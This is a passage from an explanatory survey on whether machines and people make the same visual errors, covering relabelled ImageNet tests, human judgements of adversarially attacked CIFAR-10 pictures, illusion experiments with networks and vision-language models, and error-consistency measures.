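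Guo found larger problems in ImageNet-Hard, a test made of pictures that an earlier model had failed to classify. About 32 percent of its ImageNet pictures have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo accepted the corrected labels as well as the original ones, the best model's accuracy on these pictures rose from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. But this scoring still gives a model credit for repeating a wrong label. When Guo accepted only objects that were really in the picture, and left out pictures with no ImageNet object, accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 percent. The model gained credit for 26 percent of its former errors and lost it for 13 percent of its former successes, in which it had named something that wasn't there. None of the top ten models moved more than two places in the ranking.

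Correcting the labels can therefore change many individual results while leaving the score nearly the same. This matters little for choosing the best model, but much more for comparing which pictures people and machines get wrong, because an answer that counted as right under the old label can count as wrong under the new one, or the reverse.

### When an attacked picture no longer fits its label

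Adversarial examples add a further problem, because the label was given to the picture before the attack. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked at how often that label still fits. They used adversarial training to build a network that set a record on CIFAR-10. It got 93.68 percent of the 10,000 test pictures right without an attack, and 73.71 percent under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. It got the other 2,629 pictures wrong under attack, including about 630 that it also got wrong without one.

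Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these 2,629 pictures and said whether their confidence was high or low. They then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, a vision-language model, also judged the attacked versions. The three people were on average 25 percent less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals, and each was at least 21 percent less accurate.

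Bartoldson and colleagues treated a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were not. Some of the invalid pictures showed no clear object. In about 280 of the 727 invalid pictures (39 percent), the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer.

Those 280 pictures count as shared errors only if their original labels are still correct, but the attack may have turned some of them into pictures of something else.

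#### How the 90 percent was computed

The estimate of human accuracy under attack starts from the 7,371 pictures that the network got right. Nobody showed these to the judges. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of them right and added the average number of correct human answers on the other 2,629, which comes to about 1,675:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46 percent.

They describe this as an upper bound, since people would probably miss a few of the 7,371. They also note that the attack targeted the network, so the figure doesn't show how well people would do against an attack aimed at people. The estimate rests on only three people, all of whom worked on the study.

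It comes close to a limit that the same researchers had predicted by another route. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, then fitted a formula to the loss, a measure of how badly a network does. With perfectly realistic training pictures, the formula becomes

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other constants come from the fit. A larger network makes the first term smaller, and more data does the same for the second, but E remains however large both become. Converted into accuracy, that remainder gives a ceiling of about 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

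They take the match as a sign that the ceiling comes from pictures that no longer fit their labels, which nobody can get right except by luck. This is plausible, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula extrapolates to at least a hundred million times more computing than their record network used. The human figure also depends on the network they attacked, because a different network would have failed on different pictures. Invalid pictures explain only part of the human shortfall, since the average person missed about 950 of the attacked pictures, and the study counted roughly 330 of those as valid.

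#### How much of the gap is a fault of the scoring

Bartoldson and colleagues also calculated both scores without the 727 invalid pictures:

| | All 10,000 pictures | The 9,273 valid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (upper bound) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap between them | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the invalid pictures reduces the network's distance from a perfect score from about 26 points to 21, so part of its apparent weakness came from the scoring. Its distance from people hardly changes, because the human score rises by about as much. A robust network still makes many mistakes that people don't make.

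The corrected test counts a picture as valid only if the judges recognised the original object, so it excludes any picture that fools all of them. That is sensible for measuring how far a network is from human performance, but it removes the pictures on which people and the network might make the same error.

Attacks without a fixed limit on pixel changes need even more checking, because that limit is the usual reason for trusting the original label. Fazlija (2025) tested six such attacks, which change a picture's colours or use an image generator, on 346 people and found that none produced imperceptible changes. The label can still be correct after a visible change, but someone has to check.

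### Current robustness scores

The record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen only slightly since the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 186 robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, and found none newer than 2024. The best CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28 percent when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. It has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, with an extra step after training that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MeanSparse*. It classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier.

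For ImageNet, where the leaderboard allows changes of up to 4/255, Bunzel lists a top score of 62.12 percent under attack and 78.8 percent without one. The best ordinary classifier reaches 91 percent. At least one model outside that list does better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained much larger networks on a huge collection of web images and beat the previous record by 11.4 points. They report on their project page that their largest network scores 71.0 percent under attack and 83.9 percent without one.

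Wrong labels lower a network's ImageNet score even before any attack, and some attacked pictures will no longer fit their labels, so the remaining 25 or 29 points don't measure how much worse machines see than people. But the study of CIFAR-10 found that most of the failures were on pictures that people could still recognise, so better scoring alone is unlikely to close the gap.

### When the correct label comes from somewhere else

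Looking carefully at a picture is often enough to correct its label, but some pictures don't contain enough information. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake most people can't tell from the sidewinder, a North American species that evolved to look almost the same. Volkov and colleagues settled the question by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and corrected the label to "sidewinder".

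Labels of this kind let a machine learn something that the people testing it don't know. A search query for a particular breed of dog supplies a label that many people could not have worked out from the photograph, and a network can learn from thousands of such labels. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compared two people who had practised the ImageNet categories with GoogLeNet, the winning network that year. The people and the network each had five guesses per photograph. The more accurate person had an error rate of 5.1 percent. The other missed 31 of 258 photographs, and GoogLeNet got 24 of those right.

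Medical imaging has clearer cases, because hospitals record some facts about patients independently of their scans. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks on X-rays and other scans, using the race that patients had reported as the label. The networks learned to identify reported race accurately from the scans, which radiologists can't do. The result doesn't show what the networks relied on, which could be anatomy or some difference in how hospitals take and process the images.

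In such cases, human failure doesn't imply machine failure, because the machine isn't trained to reproduce human answers. The label comes from the patient's record, just as the label for the finned lines can come from measuring them with a ruler, so the human error never enters the training data.

They also show how little people can conclude from noticing their own failure. Someone might be unable to answer a question about a picture because the information is missing, as it is when a face is blurred beyond recovery, or because it is there in a form that human vision doesn't pick up. Both feel the same to the person looking. People only learned that the scans contained the information when a machine succeeded.

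The default claim therefore fails for networks trained on such records. The training claim survives, since someone could train a network on radiologists' guesses instead. The attack claim also survives, because a network that uses information in a scan that people can't see may still change its answer when an attacker alters a few pixels.

### The case for the human standard

Outside evidence can't always replace human judgement, because for many categories there is no such evidence. Annotators relabelling ImageNet had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether the reflection of a face in a mirror is a face. Knowing everything about how the toy was made wouldn't settle whether it is a gun, because that depends on how people use the word "gun", and competent speakers are the only authorities on that. If a machine classifies such things differently from everyone else, its classification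 doesn't reveal a fact about guns that people had missed.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give some evidence that this standard is stable even for strange pictures. Their pictures came from an image generator, so there was no real object to check. When people had to choose between two categories, the other participants' majority choice predicted an individual's answer about 85 to 87 percent of the time. Four robust classifiers did no better than chance on pictures designed to make them disagree with another model. High agreement alone doesn't make people right, since most people also agree that the Müller-Lyer lines differ in length, which we can disprove with a ruler. But no comparable measurement could prove people wrong about whether a generated picture looks more like a lion or a golden retriever.

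This defence depends on the judges being competent and having suitable conditions. A quick vote among untrained workers doesn't remove the mistakes that most of them share. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label for finely divided categories was better than the average of ten from crowd workers. Instructions matter too. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person searched for objects a few dozen pixels across. They then asked for only what a viewer notices at once, which made the task more consistent but also changed which answers counted as correct.

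People can still be wrong by this standard, because a considered judgement can overrule a hasty one. Volkov and colleagues describe a case study of difficult photographs on which GPT-4o, a vision-language model, disagreed with their trained annotators. In about half of the cases, the annotators looked again and either admitted they had been wrong or added the model's answer to their own. In the other half, they kept their original answer, and the model's answer was counted as the mistake.

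## Showing machines the pictures that fool people

Illusions avoid most of these labelling problems, because researchers can measure the correct answer with a ruler or a light meter. They also allow the most direct test of the default claim. Researchers show a picture that fools people to a machine that wasn't trained to make the same mistake, and check whether it does.

Networks can be trained to misjudge illusions much as people do. *Illusions in Humans and AI*, a survey by Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), describes a 2021 experiment in which Kubota and colleagues trained networks on people's judgements of illusions. The networks came close to the human answers, and in some cases they exaggerated the illusion.

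### Networks that learned without human answers

The "rotating snakes" are a still pattern of rings, coloured black, blue, white and yellow in a repeating order, that seem to turn. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, showed the pattern to PredNet, a network that learns only to predict the next frame of a video. It was trained on unlabelled footage from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World. The researchers gave it 20 identical copies of the pattern as consecutive frames and measured how the pattern shifted between the frames PredNet predicted next. The predicted rings turned in the direction people report. When the same colours were in an order that people see as still, PredNet predicted almost no rotation.

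Networks that restore photographs show something similar with brightness and colour. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained small networks to remove noise, remove blur or correct for the colour of the lighting. They gave the networks patterns in which identical greys or colours look different to people. The networks usually shifted the greys in the direction people see, though two of the three shifted the greys in one pattern the opposite way. *The Art of Deception* (2024) reports human-like shifts in lightness, hue and saturation inside diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

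These networks can't have copied the error from people. A network that removes noise learns from pairs of noisy and clean photographs, so its target is the correct pixel values. In the notation used earlier, training moved f towards y, but an error resembling h still appeared.

The likely reason is that the network has to use context. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, while noise differs from one pixel to the next, so a network can reduce noise by estimating each pixel partly from those around it. Suppose it takes 80 percent of a pixel's own value and 20 percent of the average around it, with black as 0 and white as 1. A grey patch of 0.5 then becomes 0.6 on a white background and 0.4 on a black one. A sharpening filter has the opposite effect because it exaggerates a pixel's difference from its surroundings. With weights of 1.2 and −0.2, the same patch becomes 0.4 on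 white and 0.6 on black. People see this second effect, in which a grey square looks darker on white than on black.

In a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) found that a simple linear filter accounts for about 95 percent of the response of their small networks. To measure the size of the illusions, they took a colour patch on a coloured background and searched for the colour that produces the same response on a neutral background, as psychologists do with people. In their four-layer networks, the colours shifted about as much as they do for people, but towards the background colour instead of away from it.

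A 17-layer network that removed noise much better showed almost no illusion. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest that it was so specialised that it left these patterns unchanged, because they contain no noise. So these illusions can be a side effect of doing a task in a simple way, and may disappear when a network does the task better.

The motion result is also fragile. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it with a PredNet trained by the original researchers. They then trained ten more networks of the same design on the same footage, changing only the random starting weights. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. People vary too, and in a 1979 study of a related pattern, 41 percent saw no motion, motion in the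 opposite direction or motion that alternated. But people see rotation in a greyscale version of the snakes, and none of the networks predicted it, including ten more trained on greyscale footage.

Classifiers trained on human labels also show such effects sometimes. Yang and colleagues cite networks that were trained only to name objects in photographs, yet brightness and size illusions bias their outputs in the same direction as human judgments. This gives the default claim some support, though the networks can't have copied these effects from the object names. Whether a network makes a particular human error seems to depend on its task, its depth and even its random starting weights.

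### New drawings and eight wordings

Vision-language models raise a different problem, because their training data includes the famous illusions together with text about them. A model that answers "top" when asked to compare the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines may be responding to the fins, or it may have recognised the figure and be repeating what people have written about it.

Watanabe's 2026 study, mentioned earlier for the difference between "is longer" and "looks longer", was designed to separate these possibilities. It covers 25 classical illusions, all newly drawn with varied colours, sizes and positions. Each comes in three versions:

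- The normal version is the illusion itself.
- In the reversed version, the inducers (the parts that cause the illusion, such as the fins) are reversed. For 13 of the illusions this moves the effect to the other side, so that the bottom line should look longer instead of the top one. The other 12 ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether lines look parallel, and their reversed versions are other forms of the illusion with the same expected answer.
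- The control version has no inducers, so the picture should look the way it is.

With four drawings of each version, there were 300 pictures. Watanabe asked about each one with eight wordings, numbered as rungs of a ladder. For the Müller-Lyer lines, they were roughly as follows:

| Rung | Content of the prompt |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false statement that the line that looks shorter is slightly longer, then "which looks longer?" |
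| 0 | "Which line looks longer?" |
| 1 | The same question with a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | "Which line is actually longer?" |
| 3 | A statement that this is an illusion, then "which looks longer?" |
| 4 | A statement that it is an illusion of length, then the same question |
| 5 | The name of the illusion, then the same question |
| 6 | A statement that the lines are equal, then the same question |

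Each wording had three paraphrases, and Watanabe asked every question 16 times. Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer). That makes 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each of the four settings, or 460,800 in all.

#### The two measures

Simply counting illusion answers would give credit to a model that just prefers the word "top", and the words "even so, which looks longer?" invite an answer other than "same". For the 13 illusions with two sides, Watanabe therefore leaves out the "same" answers and calculates

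D = n(illusion side) / [n(illusion side) + n(other side)],

where n counts answers to the normal and reversed pictures together. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about each version. On the normal pictures it names the illusion side 72 times, the other side 8 times and "same" 20 times. On the reversed pictures the counts are 64, 16 and 20. Then D = 136/160 = 0.85. A model that answers "top" every time gets 100 illusion answers on the normal pictures and none on the reversed ones, so its D is 100/200 = 0.5. A value well above 0.5 means that the answers follow the fins.

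For yes-or-no questions, the measure is the stimulus effect,

Δ = p(illusion answer | normal and reversed pictures) − p(illusion answer | control pictures).

In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bowed when they cross a fan of radiating lines. If a model answers "bowed" for 95 percent of the illusion pictures and 6 percent of the controls, Δ = 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89. If it answers "bowed" for 95 percent of both, Δ is 0, because the radiating lines did not change how often it gave that answer.

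Watanabe calls an effect stimulus-driven when the 95 percent confidence interval is entirely above 0.5 for D or entirely above 0 for Δ. For D, at least 10 percent of the answers must also name a side. Otherwise a model that nearly always answered "same" could get a high D from a few answers.

#### What the models answered

| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact (rung 2) | Illusion answers after being told the truth (rung 6) | Average D at rung 6 | Stimulus-driven figures at rung 6 |
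|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The illusion answers nearly disappeared when the question was about the physical fact, but came back when it was about appearance. Naming the illusion or stating the correct answer didn't remove them. Only the warning at rung 1 reduced them, most strongly with thinking on.

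For the Müller-Lyer lines, Sonnet's D was 1.00 at rungs 0 and 6, so whenever it named a side, it named the line with outward fins. Without fins, the models answered "same" almost every time. When rung −1 added a false statement to the illusion pictures, most answers that named a side still chose the illusion side, with D between 0.81 and 0.87. Sonnet usually agreed with a false statement about the control pictures.

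Haiku without thinking also gave many illusion answers, but its average D of 0.55 means that those answers hardly followed the inducers. An experiment that counted only illusion answers would have found it nearly as susceptible as the others.

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even when the illusion was gone. They called the Fraser spiral (circles that look like a spiral) a spiral after Watanabe removed the twist that causes the effect. They also reported movement in control versions of the Pinna–Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, although people see these versions as still. The Kanizsa triangle is an illusory triangle suggested by three notched discs. When the notches face outwards, there is no triangle to see, but the models reported one in at least 90 percent of answers, and Sonnet did so more often than for the real illusion.

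For Haiku, the fifth figure was the rotating snakes. Both models reported rotation in the control version, but Sonnet with thinking almost always named the direction people see the illusion pictures turn, while Haiku named the same direction whatever the picture.

#### Whether these answers are errors

Only answers about the physical fact can count as errors. Sonnet gave the illusion answer to those questions less than 1 percent of the time, so it almost never shared the human error. For Sonnet, the results count against the default claim, at least for classical figures.

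One weakness of this conclusion is that a model could answer "same" without comparing the lines, because texts that explain the Müller-Lyer illusion also say that the lines are equal. Watanabe checked whether the models could detect a real difference of 10 percent, and in three of the four settings they were right at least 99 percent of the time, but this was on control pictures without fins. Testing with lines that have fins and really do differ would expose a model that recognises the figure and repeats the textbook answer.

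### When the difference is real

Ullman (2024) used pictures like these in *The Illusion-Illusion*. For each of ten well-known illusions, Ullman drew a look-alike in which nothing is deceptive. For example, the arrows have obviously different lengths, and the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit becomes an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the three leading models in the test, treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When they were told at the start of the prompt that the picture was a visual illusion, they did so for all or nearly all the look-alikes. They also described some of the plain control pictures as illusions.

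Ullman's scores for the original illusions can't show whether the models were fooled. A model got credit for a human-like response if it gave the illusory answer or if it explained that the circles only seem to differ. The second answer shows knowledge of the illusion and isn't an error.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?* They asked models separate multiple-choice questions about what a picture actually shows and how it appears, and asked 52 people the same questions. In their version of the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal red circles look unequal because of the black circles around them. In the matching "fake" illusion, the circle that looks larger really is larger.

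GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 genuine illusions, and Claude 3.5 did so for 17. The human participants did worse than GPT-4o. Their most common answer about the actual feature was wrong for 6 of the 16 genuine illusions in the human test. If the test had included only genuine illusions, GPT-4o would have seemed harder to fool than people.

The result reversed when Shinozaki and colleagues looked at the fake versions of the pictures that each model had got right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 3 of its 21 fakes, and Claude 3.5 for none of its 17. In nearly all of their mistakes, the models answered that one circle appears larger but that the two are actually the same size. The most common human answer was correct every time, so these pictures belong in the row of the opening table where only the machine is wrong.

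The models may have recognised the figure and recalled the textbook answer, but this explanation fits GPT-4o better than Claude 3.5. When Shinozaki and colleagues removed the surrounding circles and similar inducers from the fakes, GPT-4o got 11 of 21 right instead of 3. Claude 3.5 still got only 2 of 17 right, although little of the familiar figure remained. It may have tended to answer "same" when comparing two similar shapes.

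#### How much recognising the figure adds

Sun, Li and colleagues (*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, 2026) measured this more systematically with 27 illusions and 15 models. They altered each illusion in ten steps so that the correct answer changed, such as from "same" to "different", and made matching pictures without the inducers, the elements that cause the illusion. They asked each model whether the two things being compared were the same and whether they were different, and counted it as right only if it answered both questions correctly.

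OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 91.72 percent of the original illusions and 4.45 percent of the altered ones. The average of about 48 percent looks like guessing, but the model was nearly always right on one group and nearly always wrong on the other. Without inducers, its accuracy also fell, from 96.55 to 52.24 percent. Sun and colleagues divide the first drop by the second:

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 ≈ 1.97.

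So GPT-5's accuracy fell about twice as far when the familiar inducers were present. Its accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5 percent however large the alteration was, while people reliably noticed the larger ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, R was 1.01, as its accuracy fell by about 40 points with or without inducers. This again looks more like a general tendency to answer "same". Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was slightly more accurate on the altered illusions than on the originals.

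Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on the altered pictures by 64 points and lowered it on the originals by 84. They take the improvement as evidence that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. But the model may just have switched its usual answer from "same" to "different", which would also raise accuracy on the altered pictures and lower it on the originals. Or the inducers may now have misled GPT-5 much as they mislead people. To find out, someone would have to ask *which* circle is larger and reverse the inducers, as Watanabe did.

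### Photographs that mislead people

Photographs of everyday scenes are harder for a machine to recognise as famous illusions. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces IllusionReasoning, a benchmark of 650 such photographs with more than 3,000 questions. One photograph shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, and the question is whether the scene contains a real convertible. Three annotators first wrote down their own impressions, and Zhao and colleagues kept only photographs that misled the annotators in the way the original uploader had described.

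The benchmark scores answers against what is physically in the scene, so a model that makes the same mistake as people is marked wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 61.39 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 59.22. Turning on thinking helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5.5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 64.5 to 68.2 percent, while that of Qwen3.5, a large open model, fell from 68.0 to 64.7.

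A model can get these low scores without seeing the photographs as people do. Its wrong answer may be the mistake people make, a different mistake or a guess. Even on a yes-or-no question, where there is only one wrong answer, a model that guessed would often give it.

To look for human-like mistakes, Zhao and colleagues separately asked the models to describe each photograph freely, then sorted the descriptions by whether they matched the human misperception or the physical scene. Some matched the misperception, but about 30 to 60 percent, depending on the model, matched neither. Most of these left out the misleading part of the picture and described something safer. This is some evidence that models and people share errors in ordinary scenes, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

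Using photographs doesn't entirely rule out memory either. Zhao and colleagues found theirs by searching the web for real-world optical illusions, and the photographs came with descriptions of both the misperception and the truth. The training data for some of the models may have included the same pictures and explanations.

### Reducing the errors without retraining

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that came second in a 2026 competition based on pictures like those of Sun and colleagues. The method left the model, Claude Opus 4.6, unchanged. The test had 630 original and altered illusions of seven types. A program identified the type from the wording of the question and edited the picture accordingly. To compare two circles, for example, it isolated them from their surroundings,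 mirrored one and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size showed up as a ring. For lines that might be tilted, it drew straight reference lines beside them. The model then received a prompt written for that type of illusion and answered five times, and the majority answer was used.

An early version of the system, with simple editing and prompts, scored 56.67 percent. Better editing with reference lines raised the score to 73.10 percent, and the final prompts and voting raised it to 90.48 percent. The final system was right on 98.57 percent of the originals and 82.38 percent of the altered pictures.

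So a machine's errors on illusions can sometimes be corrected without changing its weights. But in most of the errors that Zha and colleagues set out to reduce, the model missed a real difference in a familiar figure, which people usually notice. The method also does part of the comparison for the model, much as a ruler does for a person. Some of the prompts also favour one answer. For the Müller-Lyer lines, the model was to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic. This works when the altered lines differ a lot, but it could make the model miss small differences.

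### Perception or remembered answers

There are two main explanations for a model's human-like answers about appearance. The fins may affect how the model processes the length of the lines, as they seem to in people. Or the model may have learned from text that people see the line with outward fins as longer, and repeat this when it sees such a figure. The controls differ in how well they separate these explanations:

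| Control | If the picture misleads the model as it misleads people | If the model recalls what people say | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the inducers | Illusion answers stop | They can continue if the figure is still recognisable | Continued for five figures, including the snakes for Haiku |
| Reverse the inducers | The answer changes sides | It changes sides if the model also knows the rule | Changed sides for many figures |
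| State the truth, then ask how it looks | The illusion answer persists | It persists | Persisted |
| Keep the inducers and add a large real difference | The model notices it | It may still answer "same" | GPT-5 mostly missed it |

Removing the inducers gives the clearest evidence that the models rely on memory. A model that reports a triangle when the discs don't suggest one is not having the experience people have with the Kanizsa figure. In a check before the main experiment, Watanabe also found the illusion's name and its "typical" answer in summaries of the models' thinking before the models answered.

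Reversing the inducers rules out a fixed answer such as "top", and new drawings make it unlikely that a model has memorized the particular picture. But a model could still use a rule such as "the line with outward fins looks longer". It would only have to detect which way the fins point, and its estimate of the lengths needn't change.

That the illusion persists after the viewer knows the truth is more impressive in people than in these models. In people, it suggests that the knowledge doesn't reach the part of vision that produces the illusion. A model that has learned how people describe the figure has no conflict to overcome, because people describe it the same way even after measuring it. Watanabe accepts both readings and writes, "Our data cannot tell these apart."

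A simple version of the memory explanation doesn't easily explain the results for some famous figures. In the Ponzo illusion, a standard textbook example, two equal bars lie between converging lines, and the one nearer the point where the lines meet looks longer. Sonnet's answers didn't follow the inducers (D was 0.50 or a little less). The same was true of the Jastrow illusion, in which two identical curved shapes look different in size. If Sonnet were applying remembered rules, these figures should have been easy. But the drawings may have been weak. Watanabe collected no human data, and Shinozaki and colleagues had to discard their own Ponzo figure because only 28.9 percent of people saw a difference.

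PredNet and the noise-removing networks are better evidence that a picture alone can produce such an effect, because they had no language and so no descriptions to recall. However, their illusions were often the opposite of what people see or were absent in another network of the same kind, so they don't show that a picture alone produces the effect in vision-language models.

Two further tests could help. In the first, an experimenter would show current models finned lines whose real lengths differ by various amounts and ask which line *is* longer, to check whether Sonnet's near-perfect answers to that question depend on the image. The second would measure the strength of the illusion with the matching method that Gomez-Villa and colleagues used. An experimenter would lengthen the line that looks shorter until the model favoured neither, repeat this with fins of different lengths and angles,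 and compare the results with people's. People who write about the Müller-Lyer illusion commonly say which line looks longer but seldom by how much for a particular pair of fins, so if a model matched people on that as well, the match would be much harder to explain by memory.

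## Comparing human and machine errors on the same distorted photographs

The number of illusions is limited, and the famous ones may already be in a model's training data. Distorted photographs provide far more mistakes to compare. Researchers blur clear photographs, add noise or filter out some of the detail, then ask people and machines to name the object. The right answer is the object in the clear photograph. Researchers don't design these distortions to fool a particular network, so the results help test the default claim but provide little evidence about the attack claim.

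*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) established the method for these tests. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise that limited further processing, and clicked on one of 16 everyday categories such as dog, car or chair. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 finer categories, so the researchers added up the probabilities for all the dog breeds to get a score for "dog". The study covered twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 human trials. People coped better than all three networks with every distortion except minor changes of colour.

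The networks also made different errors from people. As the pictures got worse, people's answers stayed spread fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while one network, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong noise. Networks trained on distorted photographs with their original labels beat people, but only on the distortions they had trained on. Networks trained on eight other kinds of picture scored 11 to 14 percent on one type of noise, where guessing gives about 6 percent. A network trained on that noise scored above 70 percent.

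### Which pictures, and which wrong answers

Two observers who each get 80 of 100 pictures right may miss the same 20 pictures or 40 different ones, and accuracy can't tell these cases apart. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced error consistency, which applies an older statistic called Cohen's kappa to right and wrong answers:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

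Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often this would happen if their mistakes were independent. For two observers at 80 percent accuracy, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 80 of 100 pictures, κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

| Out of 100 pictures | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
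| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 20 |

A κ of 1 means that the observers miss exactly the same pictures, 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a negative value means less overlap than chance. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of pictures on which one would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, to produce the observed agreement. In the example, that share is 37.5 percent.

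κ has a lower maximum when the person and the machine differ in accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time and a machine 95 percent. Even if the person also misses every picture the machine misses, κ can't exceed about 0.22. A machine that makes no mistakes always gets 0. A machine can therefore score as less human-like just because it is better at the task, and Klein and colleagues recommend using pictures that people get right about half the time. They also show that κ is noisy, with a 95 percent confidence interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 pictures. The gap between people and machines holds up in their reanalysis of earlier experiments, but many of the reported differences between models don't.

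Error consistency also doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match. If a person calls a bear a cat and a machine calls it a book, that counts as agreement, even though their errors differ. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who both miss a question may have nothing in common, but if they keep choosing the same wrong option, they may share a misunderstanding.

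Their measure, misclassification agreement, uses the same formula but covers only the pictures that both observers got wrong, and two answers agree only if they are the same wrong label. Suppose the observers above gave the same wrong label for 4 of the 10 pictures they both missed. If each one's wrong answers are spread evenly over 16 categories, chance agreement is 1/16, and misclassification agreement is (0.4 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) = 0.36. Ten pictures would be far too few to rely on, and this problem is common when the observers are accurate.

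### More accurate networks, different mistakes

The first results with error consistency were evidence against the default claim. One test in the 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33, while a standard network, ResNet-50, had a κ of 0.07 with people. A network designed to resemble the brain's visual system agreed with people no better. The two networks had a κ of 0.71 with each other, so their mistakes were far from random, but mostly differed from people's.

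*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger comparison, with 90 participants, 52 models and 17 sets of pictures. The 2018 experiments had shown different pictures to different people, which made it impossible to compare people picture by picture, so the new experiments showed the same pictures to several people. By then, the best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, but a large gap in error consistency remained.

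On 12 of the 17 sets, more accurate models were no more consistent with people. On the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, accuracy predicted error consistency (κ) almost perfectly. People still outperformed the models on those five sets, so the better models were approaching human accuracy, while on the other 12 they were moving past it. Because κ is limited when accuracies differ, this could explain part of the pattern, even if better recognition doesn't itself make a model's mistakes more like people's.

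The 2021 study also gives reason to doubt that the networks' mistakes come from labels. On sketches, networks that had learned their visual features without labels missed largely the same pictures as networks trained on human labels. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar photographs find the same shortcuts in them. They found that two copies of one network, trained on very different sets of pictures, agreed less than two different networks trained on the same set. If they are right, the choice of photographs affects a network's mistakes more than human labelling does.

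### Matching distortions by how hard people find them

Most of these comparisons average over mild and severe distortions, and the settings of different distortions have no common scale. Nobody can say how much blur equals a given loss of contrast just from the numbers that control them. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, use human accuracy as the common scale. They convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 100 percent, and score each distortion as

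Δ = (mean logit with the distortion − mean logit without it) / s,

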